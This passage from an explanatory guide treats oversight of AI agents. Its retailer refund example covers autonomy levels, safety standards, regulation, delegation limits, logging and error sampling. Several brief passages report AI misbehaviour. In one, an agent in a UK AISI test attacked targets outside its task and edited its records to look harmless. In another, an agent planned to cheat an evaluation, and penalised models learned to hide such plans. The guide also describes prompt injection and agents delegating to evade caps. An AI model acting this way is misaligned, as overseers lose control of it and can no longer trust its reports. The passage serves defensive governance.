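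There is some evidence that agents' errors come in runs. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that accounting for earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in two datasets of agents' work. The analysis is exploratory, and one test set contained only 52 incidents. If the pattern also holds for refunds, several errors in a morning would be a reason to bring back human review temporarily, even if the monthly average still looked acceptable.

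Averages are also a poor guide when nobody can undo the harm. The retailer can ask for a $40 overpayment back or write it off, but it has no similar remedy if the full-access version reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner. Multiplying a dollar figure for that harm by a small probability would produce a modest expected cost, but would not settle whether the retailer should take the risk at all. It would be better to prevent the agent from disclosing addresses.

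The table also leaves out harm to customers, because it counts only the retailer's losses. If 40 of the 95 small errors were refunds that the agent wrongly refused, the retailer would keep $1,600 that it owed to customers, and its costs would appear to fall. The scoring in *Argo-Bench* similarly omits the harm to customers who are wrongly banned. It values each wrongful ban at the profit margin the platform loses, about $33 on average, and each missed abuser at about $216. By that measure, the platform would be financially better off if it banned six innocent customers to catch one abuser.

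A retailer could add customers' losses to its calculation, but the customers would still bear a risk that someone else chose for them. That makes the risk harder to justify than an equal risk to the retailer's own money.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue for a ban on the grounds that risk to people rises with autonomy, but they do not estimate costs. They consider how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, are each affected as the system takes over more decisions. Their scale of autonomy has five levels, from a model whose output does not affect what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code.

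One of their reasons is that errors build up over a long task. Steps that seem safe individually can also combine to cause harm. People tend to trust a system that is usually right, which makes them less likely to notice when it is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues' security argument applies most directly to the highest level of autonomy. At the other four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can set limits such as blocking it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code could create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues accept that greater autonomy can make agents more efficient and more helpful, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People found the error by comparing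 different warning systems.

One reply is that rising risk alone does not rule out more autonomy. The retailer lost more to errors when it stopped reviewing small refunds, but it saved almost $16,000 a month overall. The value-by-value analysis shows whether each risk rises or falls, but not its size, so it cannot show that the risks outweigh the benefits. This reply is strong for reversible losses that a firm can measure, but much weaker for the missile warning. The burden of checking that warning was small compared with the harm of a nuclear war, so weighing the two would also favour keeping people involved.

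The paper also defines full autonomy inconsistently. Its introduction refers to systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels includes any agent that creates and runs new code. By the table's definition, an ordinary coding agent is fully autonomous even if it works in a sealed environment and asks before every action. Banning such agents would prohibit much of what agents are most commonly used for today. The introduction's definition is easier to defend, but it doesn't specify which constraints are strong enough.

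Supporters of more autonomy could also argue that automatic limits protect people better than a tired reviewer does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, lends this some support by arguing that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading closely, and, as with older automation, they get less practice at the task. If this is right, the semi-autonomous systems that the 2025 paper preferred are less safe than they appear.

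The 2026 paper calls for agents designed around the needs of their overseers, and for breaks, job rotation and regular practice without AI. It does not conclude that firms should remove people. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They agree that better explanations would help, but note that a tired reviewer may not read those carefully either. Much of their evidence comes from older automation, short studies and users' own accounts, so it is still unclear how quickly oversight of current agents deteriorates.

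Automatic limits can fail too. In the UK AISI test, Mythos 5 attacked targets outside its task, which supports the worry that capable agents will not stay within the limits people intend. But AISI had given it internet access, so an opponent of the ban could argue that the agent had too much authority, and that the remedy is to remove the access rather than add a human reviewer.

Critics of full autonomy also disagree about whether their objection is permanent. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that deploying fully autonomous agents in complex settings is premature "at this stage of development", which suggests that better agents could make it acceptable. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reject any time limit because they think some of their arguments will always apply. They define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop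 its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight, whether or not it writes code.

Adewumi and colleagues base some of their case on weak evidence. They cite OECD figures in which AI incidents reported by the media rose from below 100 to over 600 after early 2023, but AI use also grew enormously in that period. Other parts of their case do not depend on error rates. They answer the objection that people slow progress down by arguing that removing people would take away their autonomy and their chance to contribute. Someone who accepts that argument could oppose full autonomy even for an agent that made fewer mistakes than any person.

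The dispute would matter more to the retailer if it wanted an agent that could rewrite the refund policy or build its own tools, because it would then have no past error rate or maximum loss to use in the calculation.

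## Setting levels of authority and the controls each requires

It makes sense for the retailer to review large refunds and let small ones through, because a mistake on a large refund loses more money. The agent's other actions differ even more in the harm they can do. Looking up an order changes nothing in the retailer's systems, while changing the address on an account can send a customer's parcels to a thief. The retailer should therefore set permissions separately for each action, then work out which records, tests and limits each permission requires.

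Few organisations report having mature rules of this kind. Deloitte, which sells consulting on AI, surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents, which for Deloitte includes live monitoring, audit trails, and clear boundaries between the decisions agents make alone and those that need approval. The leaders were judging their own organisations, and one with clear boundaries but poor audit trails could have answered either way, so the other 79% may well have some rules. But 74% of respondents expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027, so at least 53% expected this without yet having a mature model.

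### Listing and grading actions

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every action the agent's permissions allow, including actions nobody intends it to take.
2. Grade each action by the harm it could do and the chance of stopping or undoing it.
3. Assign each action a level of authority.
4. Attach the observability, validation and controls that the level requires, and withhold the permission until they are in place.

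The list should come from the agent's actual access, because a job description will leave things out. If the agent's login can also delete accounts, deletion belongs on the list. The retailer would probably remove that access, but only once someone notices it.

A grade should reflect how severe the harm could be, whether the retailer could reverse it, how many people or records it would affect, how fast it would happen, and whether a person would have a chance to intervene. For the refund agent, the answers might look like this:

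| Action | Harm from a mistake | Reversible? | People affected | Speed and chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | The wrong person sees a customer's details | No | One, or many if the agent can search all orders | Immediate; no chance |
| Draft a refund | A clerk approves a wrong amount | Yes, until payment | One | A clerk sees it first |
| Pay up to $50 | A small loss | Partly, if the customer returns the money | One, or thousands if the policy is wrong | Seconds; an alert could stop a run of payments but not the first |
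| Pay more than $50 | A loss of hundreds of dollars | Partly | One | Payment can wait for a clerk |
| Change an address | Parcels and private information go to a stranger | The record is, but a delivered parcel is not | One household | The change can wait for a check |
| Change the refund policy | Every later refund may be wrong | The policy is, but most payments are not | Every customer with a complaint | Takes effect at once |

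One or two bad answers should be enough to raise the grade. Suppose the retailer instead scored each question from 1 to 5 and took the average. Revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner would score 5 for severity and irreversibility but 1 for everything else, so it would average 2.6, which is below the middle of the scale.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates factors that make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data, from factors that make it more likely, such as complex tasks, loose instructions and contact with outside systems. The refund agent's outside contact makes failure more likely because it reads messages from strangers, and a dishonest customer could hide instructions to the agent in a complaint (a prompt injection). Stability Solutions, a company described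 in the guidance, gives its internal agents access to as much company information as possible. But it gave its first agent for outsiders a restricted set of data and had staff vet messages before the agent read them.

IMDA also describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, graded its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes and software releases.

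The Dayos example shows that careful grading can still leave most of the work to an agent, though the account comes from the company and includes no error rates. Dayos puts password resets in its lowest tier, for actions it considers reversible without lasting damage, which seems too lenient. If the agent resets a password for someone impersonating an employee, changing it again will not recover the files that person has copied. The agent asks the user to confirm that the problem is solved, but an impostor would confirm it, and an audit two weeks later would come too late. A grade for reversibility should cover the consequences of an action as well as the record it changes.

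### Scales of autonomy

An organisation can use a published scale to help assign levels. Such scales are much older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The most familiar is probably SAE J3016, which grades cars from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

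Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role of the agent's user:

1. An operator makes the plans and decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives the agent preferences and feedback while it leads the work, but may have no way to take over directly.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
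5. An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but cannot otherwise change what it does.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, has a draft scale based more closely on permission. Its chief executive proposed the scale for discussion in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026). At level 0, the AI only gives information. It needs approval for each action at level 1 and for a whole plan or batch of actions at level 2. At level 3, it acts alone within set boundaries and asks a person about anything beyond them. At level 4, people only monitor it and handle exceptions. At level 5, which Reavis considers unsuitable for any business today, it can set its own goals.

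The same arrangement can have quite different numbers on the two scales:

| How the refund agent works | User's role in Feng and colleagues | Level in Reavis |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up orders on request, and a clerk decides and pays | Operator (1) | 0 |
| It drafts each refund and pays once a clerk approves | Operator (1) | 1 |
| It pays 200 refunds after a clerk approves the list | No clear match | 2 |
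| It pays up to $50 alone and passes larger refunds to staff | Approver (4) | 3 |
| It pays any refund while staff watch and can switch it off | Observer (5) | 4 |
| It decides what the refund policy should achieve and rewrites it | Observer (5) | 5 |

If a company banned "level 5 agents", the refund agent that staff only watch would be banned under one scale and allowed under the other. Role names are also ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the level 2 "consultant" is an AI that a person has to invoke. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the person, and the agent leads the work. A policy should therefore describe what the agent may do without approval, and can add a level number as shorthand.

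Reavis also suggests that a business owner could approve level 1, a manager and the security team level 2, and a formal review board level 3, while level 4 would need an executive to accept the risk in writing. Reviews would be yearly at level 1 and perhaps weekly at level 4. There is no evidence yet that these rules reduce errors, but they require a team that wants more autonomy for an agent to persuade more senior people. Reavis estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification.

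### What one scale leaves out

A scale of autonomy does not measure access, so an agent that sorts complaints into folders and one that pays refunds of up to $5,000 could both be at Reavis's level 3.

Different levels can also suggest a bigger difference in risk than actually exists. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs a user's approval to do it. The agents are at different levels, but if the user can approve with one easy click, the risks are similar.

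IMDA uses two scales, one for autonomy and one for "action-space", the range of actions an agent's tools and permissions allow. In its example, one coding agent can search and read any file without asking, but cannot change files or access external systems. Another can browse the web and change files, but only with approval at each step. The first agent has more autonomy but less authority. Which is riskier depends on whether the files contain passwords and how carefully someone reads the approval requests.

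Reavis reaches a similar conclusion and proposes setting controls for each combination of autonomy level and type of action. For payments, the controls could be approval of each transaction at level 1, limits on batches at level 2, and limits on amounts and recipients at level 3. Reavis leaves open whether any AI should have level 4 autonomy over payments, and whether one system should have a single level.

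A single level of authority for the refund agent would force the retailer to choose between having clerks approve every $10 refund and letting address changes go through unchecked. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, applies different rules to different actions. According to IMDA, it can read files without approval but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts only until the end of the session. Users can relax the rules for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

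### A military precedent

Engineers had to assess control and potential harm together long before AI agents existed. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a safety standard from 2012, covers military systems and the software in them. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, they combine severity with the degree of control the software has, because they cannot estimate its reliability in the same way, according to a passage from the standard quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools.

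The standard has five categories of control:

- **Autonomous** software controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing can detect a problem and intervene in time.
- **Semi-autonomous** software also controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene.
- **Redundant fault-tolerant** software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and independent backups guard against each known hazard.
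- **Influential** software gives an operator information for decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to prevent an accident.
- **No safety impact** covers everything else.

Severity has four grades. Catastrophic harm includes death or a loss of at least $10 million, and critical harm includes permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal harm includes an injury that makes someone miss a day of work or a loss of at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible.

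Each combination of control and severity has a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work. A presentation from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, reproduces the matrix:

| Control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
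| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work.

Suppose software opens a fuel valve, and too much pressure could kill a technician, which is a catastrophic harm. If nothing else could close the valve in time, the software is autonomous and has an index of 1. Adding an independent pressure switch that closes the valve makes the software semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1. The index becomes 2, a less critical level, if an operator must complete the command to open the valve and independent backups guard against excess pressure. It becomes 3 if the software only displays information and the operator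 does not need to act on it to prevent an accident. If the worst outcome were a permanent partial disability instead, the indexes for these four designs would be 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The standard treats a display as semi-autonomous if the operator must react to it immediately to prevent an accident, even though the display cannot move anything. Similarly, an agent that warns a clerk about fraud formally only gives advice, but a clerk who has ten seconds to respond has no time to do anything except follow it.

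Engineers have to treat missing evidence as a risk. In NDIA's summary, they start with a hazard, then determine the software's control over it, the index and the required tasks. If they have not completed those tasks, they assign a risk level, which the standard sets at high for index 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. Someone with the authority to accept that risk then has to decide whether to go ahead. A retailer could adopt the same rule for an agent whose tests are late.

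The faulty policy update that cost the retailer $120,000 would count as marginal harm. If nothing could stop the payments, the agent would be autonomous and have an index of 3. A spending cap that held the loss to $4,000 would make the harm negligible and change the index to 4, a less critical level. But a $40 error and a $90,000 error are both negligible under the standard's financial thresholds, so the retailer would need thresholds that suit its own finances. A shop with $50,000 in the bank might treat a $20,000 loss as critical.

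The standard would also be difficult to apply to an AI model at index 1, because nobody can inspect the billions of numbers inside a language model the way engineers read ordinary code line by line. Engineers can inspect the payments system that enforces the cap, so for severe harms the retailer should rely on that software to stop the payment and let the model only propose it.

GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version. According to another NDIA presentation, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, and the Air Force was to prepare a revision, 882F, if officials approved. The revision doesn't appear to have come out yet.

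### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act also links oversight to autonomy and harm, but it has no matrix and does not specify how much oversight a given level of autonomy requires. Article 14(3) requires human oversight of a high-risk AI system to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, or do both.

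Article 14(3) does not apply yet. High-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

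Annex III includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Ordinary refunds are not on the list, so Article 14(3) would probably not cover the retailer's agent even in 2028. That could change if the retailer also had the agent decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. One new task can change an agent's legal position even if the model and its autonomy stay the same. According to AKOS, the delay does not affect the transparency rules for AI systems that interact directly with people, which matter to a retailer whose agent chats with customers in the EU.

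Singapore's guidance is more practical but has less legal force. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026, and the May version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). IMDA recommends limiting an agent's access, tools and freedom in advance, and requiring human approval at significant points. It also prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt.

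IMDA's guidance on payments is open to interpretation. It recommends approval before irreversible actions and lists payments as an example, which seems to rule out unreviewed small refunds. But it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. On that basis, the retailer could defend unreviewed $50 refunds if it openly decided that it could tolerate the remaining risk. IMDA asks organisations to make that judgment themselves and does not propose a threshold.

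### Four levels for the refund agent

There are no official levels to copy, so the retailer has to write its own. The table below gives four, and each includes the requirements of the rows above it.

| Level | The agent's actions | Observability | Validation | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read and propose | Look up an order; draft a refund of any size | A log of every record read and every draft | Staff compare a sample of drafts with the correct amounts | Read-only access, limited to the customer who complained |
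| 2. Act after approval | Pay more than $50; change an address | A record of who approved the action and what they saw | Tests on past cases of the same action; checks that clerks catch errors | The system refuses any action without approval; it saves the old record first |
| 3. Act alone within limits | Pay up to $50; add a note to a case | Alerts for unusual runs of refunds | A measured error rate for small refunds; tests with dishonest complaints | Caps per refund, order, customer and hour; a switch that stops payments |
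| 4. Act alone without a limit on each action | None at present | Live monitoring with someone always on call | A long record at level 3; tests of rare, large failures | A fixed total budget; written acceptance of the risk by an executive |

One complaint can involve several levels. If a customer wants $30 back and also reports a new address, the agent can pay the refund immediately but must wait for a clerk before changing the address. The original full-access version would have put both actions at level 4. The retailer has not shown that the agent handles large refunds and account changes well enough for level 4, and clerks can approve 500 large refunds a month for about $1,000.

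Some actions should not be available to the agent at any level of authority. The agent has no reason to rewrite the refund policy, delete an account or change its own permissions, so the retailer should withhold the tools for these actions rather than rely on a written prohibition.

Each row lists the controls that its most harmful action needs, and the retailer can relax them for other actions in the row if it records why. For example, adding a note to a case is at level 3 because the agent does it alone, but a mistaken note does little harm. The agent's notes should be logged and limited to its own cases, but an hourly cap or hostile testing would be excessive.

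The pharmaceutical company MSD, known as Merck in the United States, uses a similar approach across a workforce of 75,000. IMDA reports that MSD has five levels, based on an agent's permissions, data access and human oversight. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick approval, those at the middle levels need an impact assessment, and those at the top need a technical architecture review. MSD is also installing software that enforces its policies while agents run. As in the four-step procedure, the controls come first, and MSD will not enable the higher levels until that software is in place.

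A level should apply only to the agent and setting that the retailer assessed. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the maximum autonomy for an agent in a particular environment. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent or the environment. If the retailer gave the agent a tool for issuing gift cards, the retailer should set a level for that action and review the levels of the others. Levels can also fall temporarily. Reavis suggests that an agent could drop from level 3 to level 1 when monitoring finds something odd.

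### Permissions based on job titles

An agent's authority needs to be graded separately because the permissions of the person it helps or replaces may be too broad for it. A refund clerk, for example, may be able to pay refunds of any size, edit accounts and see every customer's history, since clerks occasionally need to do all of these. An organisation gives a clerk such broad permissions partly because the clerk works slowly, can recognise a strange request and may be fired for abusing them. An agent with the same permissions could repeat a misunderstanding thousands of times overnight.

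IMDA advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This is a sensible upper limit, but an agent should not get all of its user's authority by default. If the retailer's finance director uses an agent to summarise invoices, the agent needs to read invoices but does not need the director's authority to sign contracts. The level of authority should depend on the action. Seniority should affect who may approve that level, as Reavis proposes.

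### Small permissions that combine

Two actions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the retailer lets its agent update a customer's email address without approval, because the change is easy to reverse. The agent can also send a password-reset link to the address on file. A thief who persuades the agent to do both can take over the account. The retailer would miss this risk if it graded each action separately.

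Repeating one action can have the same effect. If the only limit is $50 per refund, the agent could pay a $500 claim in ten parts, so level 3 in the table also caps refunds per order, per customer and per hour.

The retailer cannot grade every combination, because ten permitted actions make 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered sequences of three different actions. It is more practical to start with the worst results, such as a stolen account or an emptied refund budget, and work out which sequences could produce them. IMDA recommends a related method called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. In the email example, the retailer would trace the thief's message to the agent, then to the customer record, then to the reset link. It could break that path by blocking password resets for a few days after any change of email address.

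Standing approvals can combine in a similar way. IMDA describes a developer who has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation from a website. A later command might begin the same way but also write a file to the developer's computer. A system that checked only the beginning of the command would let it through. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a command looks riskier than the one the developer accepted.

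### Agents that pass on authority

Agents can also get around their limits by asking other agents to act. Suppose the retailer has a shipping agent that can send replacement goods worth up to $300. The refund agent, which has a $50 cap, cannot pay a customer $200, but it could ask the shipping agent for a $200 replacement. If the shipping agent checks only its own limit, the refund agent's cap does not prevent the loss. The request should carry the refund agent's limit, so the lowest limit in the chain applies.

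An agent that creates copies of itself raises a similar problem. If ten copies can each spend $4,000 an hour, the retailer could lose $40,000 an hour while every copy stays within its limit. All the copies should share one spending limit.

According to IMDA, current systems for granting access have trouble with agents that create other agents, because they are usually designed for one identifiable user with fixed permissions. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, making permissions temporary and non-transferable by default, and recording any delegation. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, does some of this for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent can use and the maximum total it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any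 that the credential doesn't allow.

Scales of autonomy can also hide delegation. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI. An agent with a "user as approver" could therefore get all its approvals from a second agent. If the retailer wants a clerk to approve large refunds, its rule should require approval by a person.

By default, MSD confines the agents in software it buys to that software. An agent in a sales program, for example, could not act in the finance system unless MSD allowed it. This rule prevents some useful automation, but it stops agents from combining permissions across systems that nobody has tested together.

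Even agents that stay within their authority can work against each other. IMDA describes a customer-service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. The first could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks. A retailer using both should decide in advance which one prevails, and could have the service agent check the threshold before offering a refund.

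## Recording and monitoring what agents do

A clerk who approves every refund sees many of the agent's mistakes before they cost anything. When the agent pays refunds without approval, the retailer has to find mistakes through records and alerts, so it needs more of both as the agent's authority increases. Each row of this table adds to the rows above it.

| Level | Action and permission | Inputs | Result | Live alerts |
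|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read and propose | Every record read and every draft, with the login used | The complaint, order and policy behind each draft | Whether the clerk accepted, changed or rejected the draft | The agent opens another customer's records |
| 2. Act after approval | Who approved the action, and when | What the clerk saw before approving | Whether the payment or new address matches what the clerk approved | An action has no matching approval |
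| 3. Act alone within limits | The rule and cap that allowed the action | The full reply from every system the agent consulted | Whether customers got the right amount, checked on a sample | Refunds bunch up by hour, customer or order; lookups keep failing |
| 4. Act alone without a limit on each action | How much of the total budget remains | Changes to the model, instructions or tools, as they happen | Payments compared with the accounts throughout the day | All of these, sent to a person who can stop the agent |

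According to TechRadar's *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back*, Gartner similarly recommends continuous monitoring and a clear owner for agents that act alone, with people reviewing exceptions, audit logs and overall results instead of each action.

### Knowing which agents exist

The retailer also needs an inventory of its agents, whatever their level. Each entry should give the agent's purpose, model, logins, tools and levels of authority, and name a person responsible for the agent.

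Many firms lack a complete list of their agents. In the Cequence survey, 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand and 28% had only partial visibility, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. The survey report concludes that 47% cannot reliably list their agents. That seems harsh on firms with a manual inventory, since a well-kept spreadsheet is enough for six agents. A spreadsheet is less likely to work for a firm that buys agents from several suppliers, and the Cloud Security Alliance found that 43% of organisations use four or more agent platforms.

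Every agent also needs its own login. If a refund agent and a shipping agent share one, the payments system cannot record which of them paid a customer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 54.5% of the firms in the Cequence survey required and enforced a separate identity for every agent, and another 32.2% required it but did not enforce it consistently.

An inventory should include agents that nobody uses any more, because their logins may still work. The survey report found that many abandoned pilots had kept their access to live systems. It is less clear how many pilots firms abandon. According to TechInformed, the widely quoted figure of about 30% is the share of respondents who said that most of their pilots that never reached production had been paused or dropped. It is not the share of all pilots that were abandoned.

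It is also often unclear who is responsible for monitoring AI. Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries for a report published in October 2026. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports that 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI, and 42% said the main difficulty was that a different team was responsible. At the retailer, customer service might assume that the payments team watches the refund agent, while the payments team assumes the software engineers do.

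### One wrong refund

Suppose a customer buys a lamp in a sale for $25, down from its usual price of $45. It arrives broken, the customer asks for a refund, and the small-refund version pays $45. A complete set of records would look like this:

| Record | What it contains | What the retailer could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The lamp is broken; no mention of a price | Whether the customer claimed to have paid $45, or hid instructions to the agent |
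| Agent's instructions | A line added on Monday: if the order is unavailable, use the catalogue price | Whether a recent change contributed |
| Order lookup | The request, and a refusal because the agent had sent too many | Whether the order system supplied a wrong price, a right one or none |
| Catalogue lookup | A price of $45 | Where the $45 came from |
| Permission check | Approved, because the refund was under the $50 cap | Whether the agent broke a limit or the limit let the error through |
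| Payment | $45 to the customer's card, with the bank's reference | Whether the money left, and whether it left twice |
| Sales accounts | The customer paid $25 | That the refund was wrong |

The reply to the order lookup is the easiest of these to leave out, but the retailer needs it most because it helps identify what went wrong. Suppose the log recorded only that the agent queried the order system and then paid $45. The system might have returned $45, returned $25 that the agent misread, or returned nothing. The retailer would need to correct its order data in the first case, look for a better model in the second, and have the agent wait and try again in the third, but without the reply it could easily choose the wrong fix.

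*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a similar case, in which a support agent gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from reading a customer's order history. The paper sorts causes into three groups: how developers built the system, the conditions it ran under, and errors in how it understood or carried out the task. Causes from different groups often combine. The lamp refund happened only because of both a blocked lookup and Monday's instruction, so the retailer could have prevented it by fixing either.

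The log should hold the reply itself, because a link to the order would show the current version, which someone may have corrected since. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed format for agents' logs, stores a hash of each source the agent used, a short code that changes if the source does. The retailer could use the hash to tell that the order had changed since the agent read it, but not to recover the earlier version. The format also records who approved an action, what they saw, which version of the rules applied, and which other agent, if any, requested the action.

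An agent should not be able to edit its own records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence, and that a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. An agent might also alter its records without an attacker. In the UK AISI test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. A separate system should write the retailer's log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

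Complete records don't guarantee that anyone will find the cause of a failure. A person could read the records of the lamp refund in a few minutes, but it is much harder to find the decisive mistake in hours of work by several agents, and software that tries to do so is often wrong. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) named the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0% of the time. Another method, *FALAT* (2026), found the decisive step in 46.0% of one set of failures and 29.1% of a harder set. Newer models may do better.

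In the Splunk survey, 62% of respondents often used agents to investigate faults in their computer systems, and 86% said AI had made it faster to detect problems. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* that 14% said recovery had become slower since agents arrived. Palmer describes the same 14% as finding problems harder to detect and resolve, partly because staff spent extra time checking whether the agent was right. This figure is about using agents to investigate faults, so it does not show that failures caused by agents take longer to fix.

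### Why stated reasoning is not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and staff can also ask an agent to explain its actions afterwards. For the lamp, the agent might write that the order total was $45 and the item arrived broken, so a full refund was due. This explanation seems complete even though the agent never received an order total. An investigator who had only the reasoning would blame the order system.

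A model generates its reasoning the same way as its other output, and the text may omit or misstate what influenced the decision. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that the system that acted may also produce the explanation, the check and the statement of confidence that justify the action. A model's statements can also differ from its actions, as the replays of the UK AISI incident showed.

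An agent's recorded reasoning can give investigators a lead. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites 2025 research by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. But Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating could teach it to hide the behaviour. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore not enough to clear an agent.

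Published advice differs on whether to keep the agent's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves it out and records only the action the model proposed. It would make sense for the retailer to keep the reasoning for a short time, label it as the agent's own account, and base any finding on records from the retailer's order and payment systems.

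It can test a suspected cause by replaying the case in a copy of its systems that cannot move money. It might run the lamp complaint 20 times with the order lookup blocked and 20 times with it working. If the agent pays $45 in 18 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the blocked lookup almost certainly mattered, regardless of what the agent wrote. One replay of each would not be enough because agents often handle the same task differently each time. FALAT similarly tests whether correcting a particular step would have been enough to produce the right result.

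### How much to review

The retailer lacks the resources to study the records of all 10,000 refunds a month, but it can review every action that could do serious harm and a random sample of the rest. For the refund agent, that means all 500 large refunds, every address change, and 300 of the 9,500 small refunds.

If a share p of actions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one wrong action is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula that gave the effect of exposure. With 1% of refunds wrong and a sample of 300, the chance is:

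1 − 0.99^300 = 95.1%

This also works in reverse. If the retailer checks 300 refunds and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The sample needed for a 95% chance of finding an error grows quickly as errors become rarer:

| Share of actions that are wrong | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
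| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures hold only if clerks recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, the chance of finding at least one error in 300 refunds falls to 91%, and the retailer needs a sample of 373 to get back to 95%. Clerks will probably catch more if they work out the correct refund before they see what the agent paid.

Reviewing a sample of 300 small refunds a month at $2 each would cost $600, compared with $19,000 for reviewing all of them. But the sample would contain only about 3 of the month's 95 wrong small refunds, and those 3 would already have been paid. Its purpose is to measure the error rate, which takes time to do precisely. Three errors in 300 suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. After six months, 18 errors in 1,800 would narrow the range to between 0.6% and 1.6%.

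A few details affect how much the sample is worth:

- Software should choose the refunds at random. If clerks choose, they may pick the short cases.
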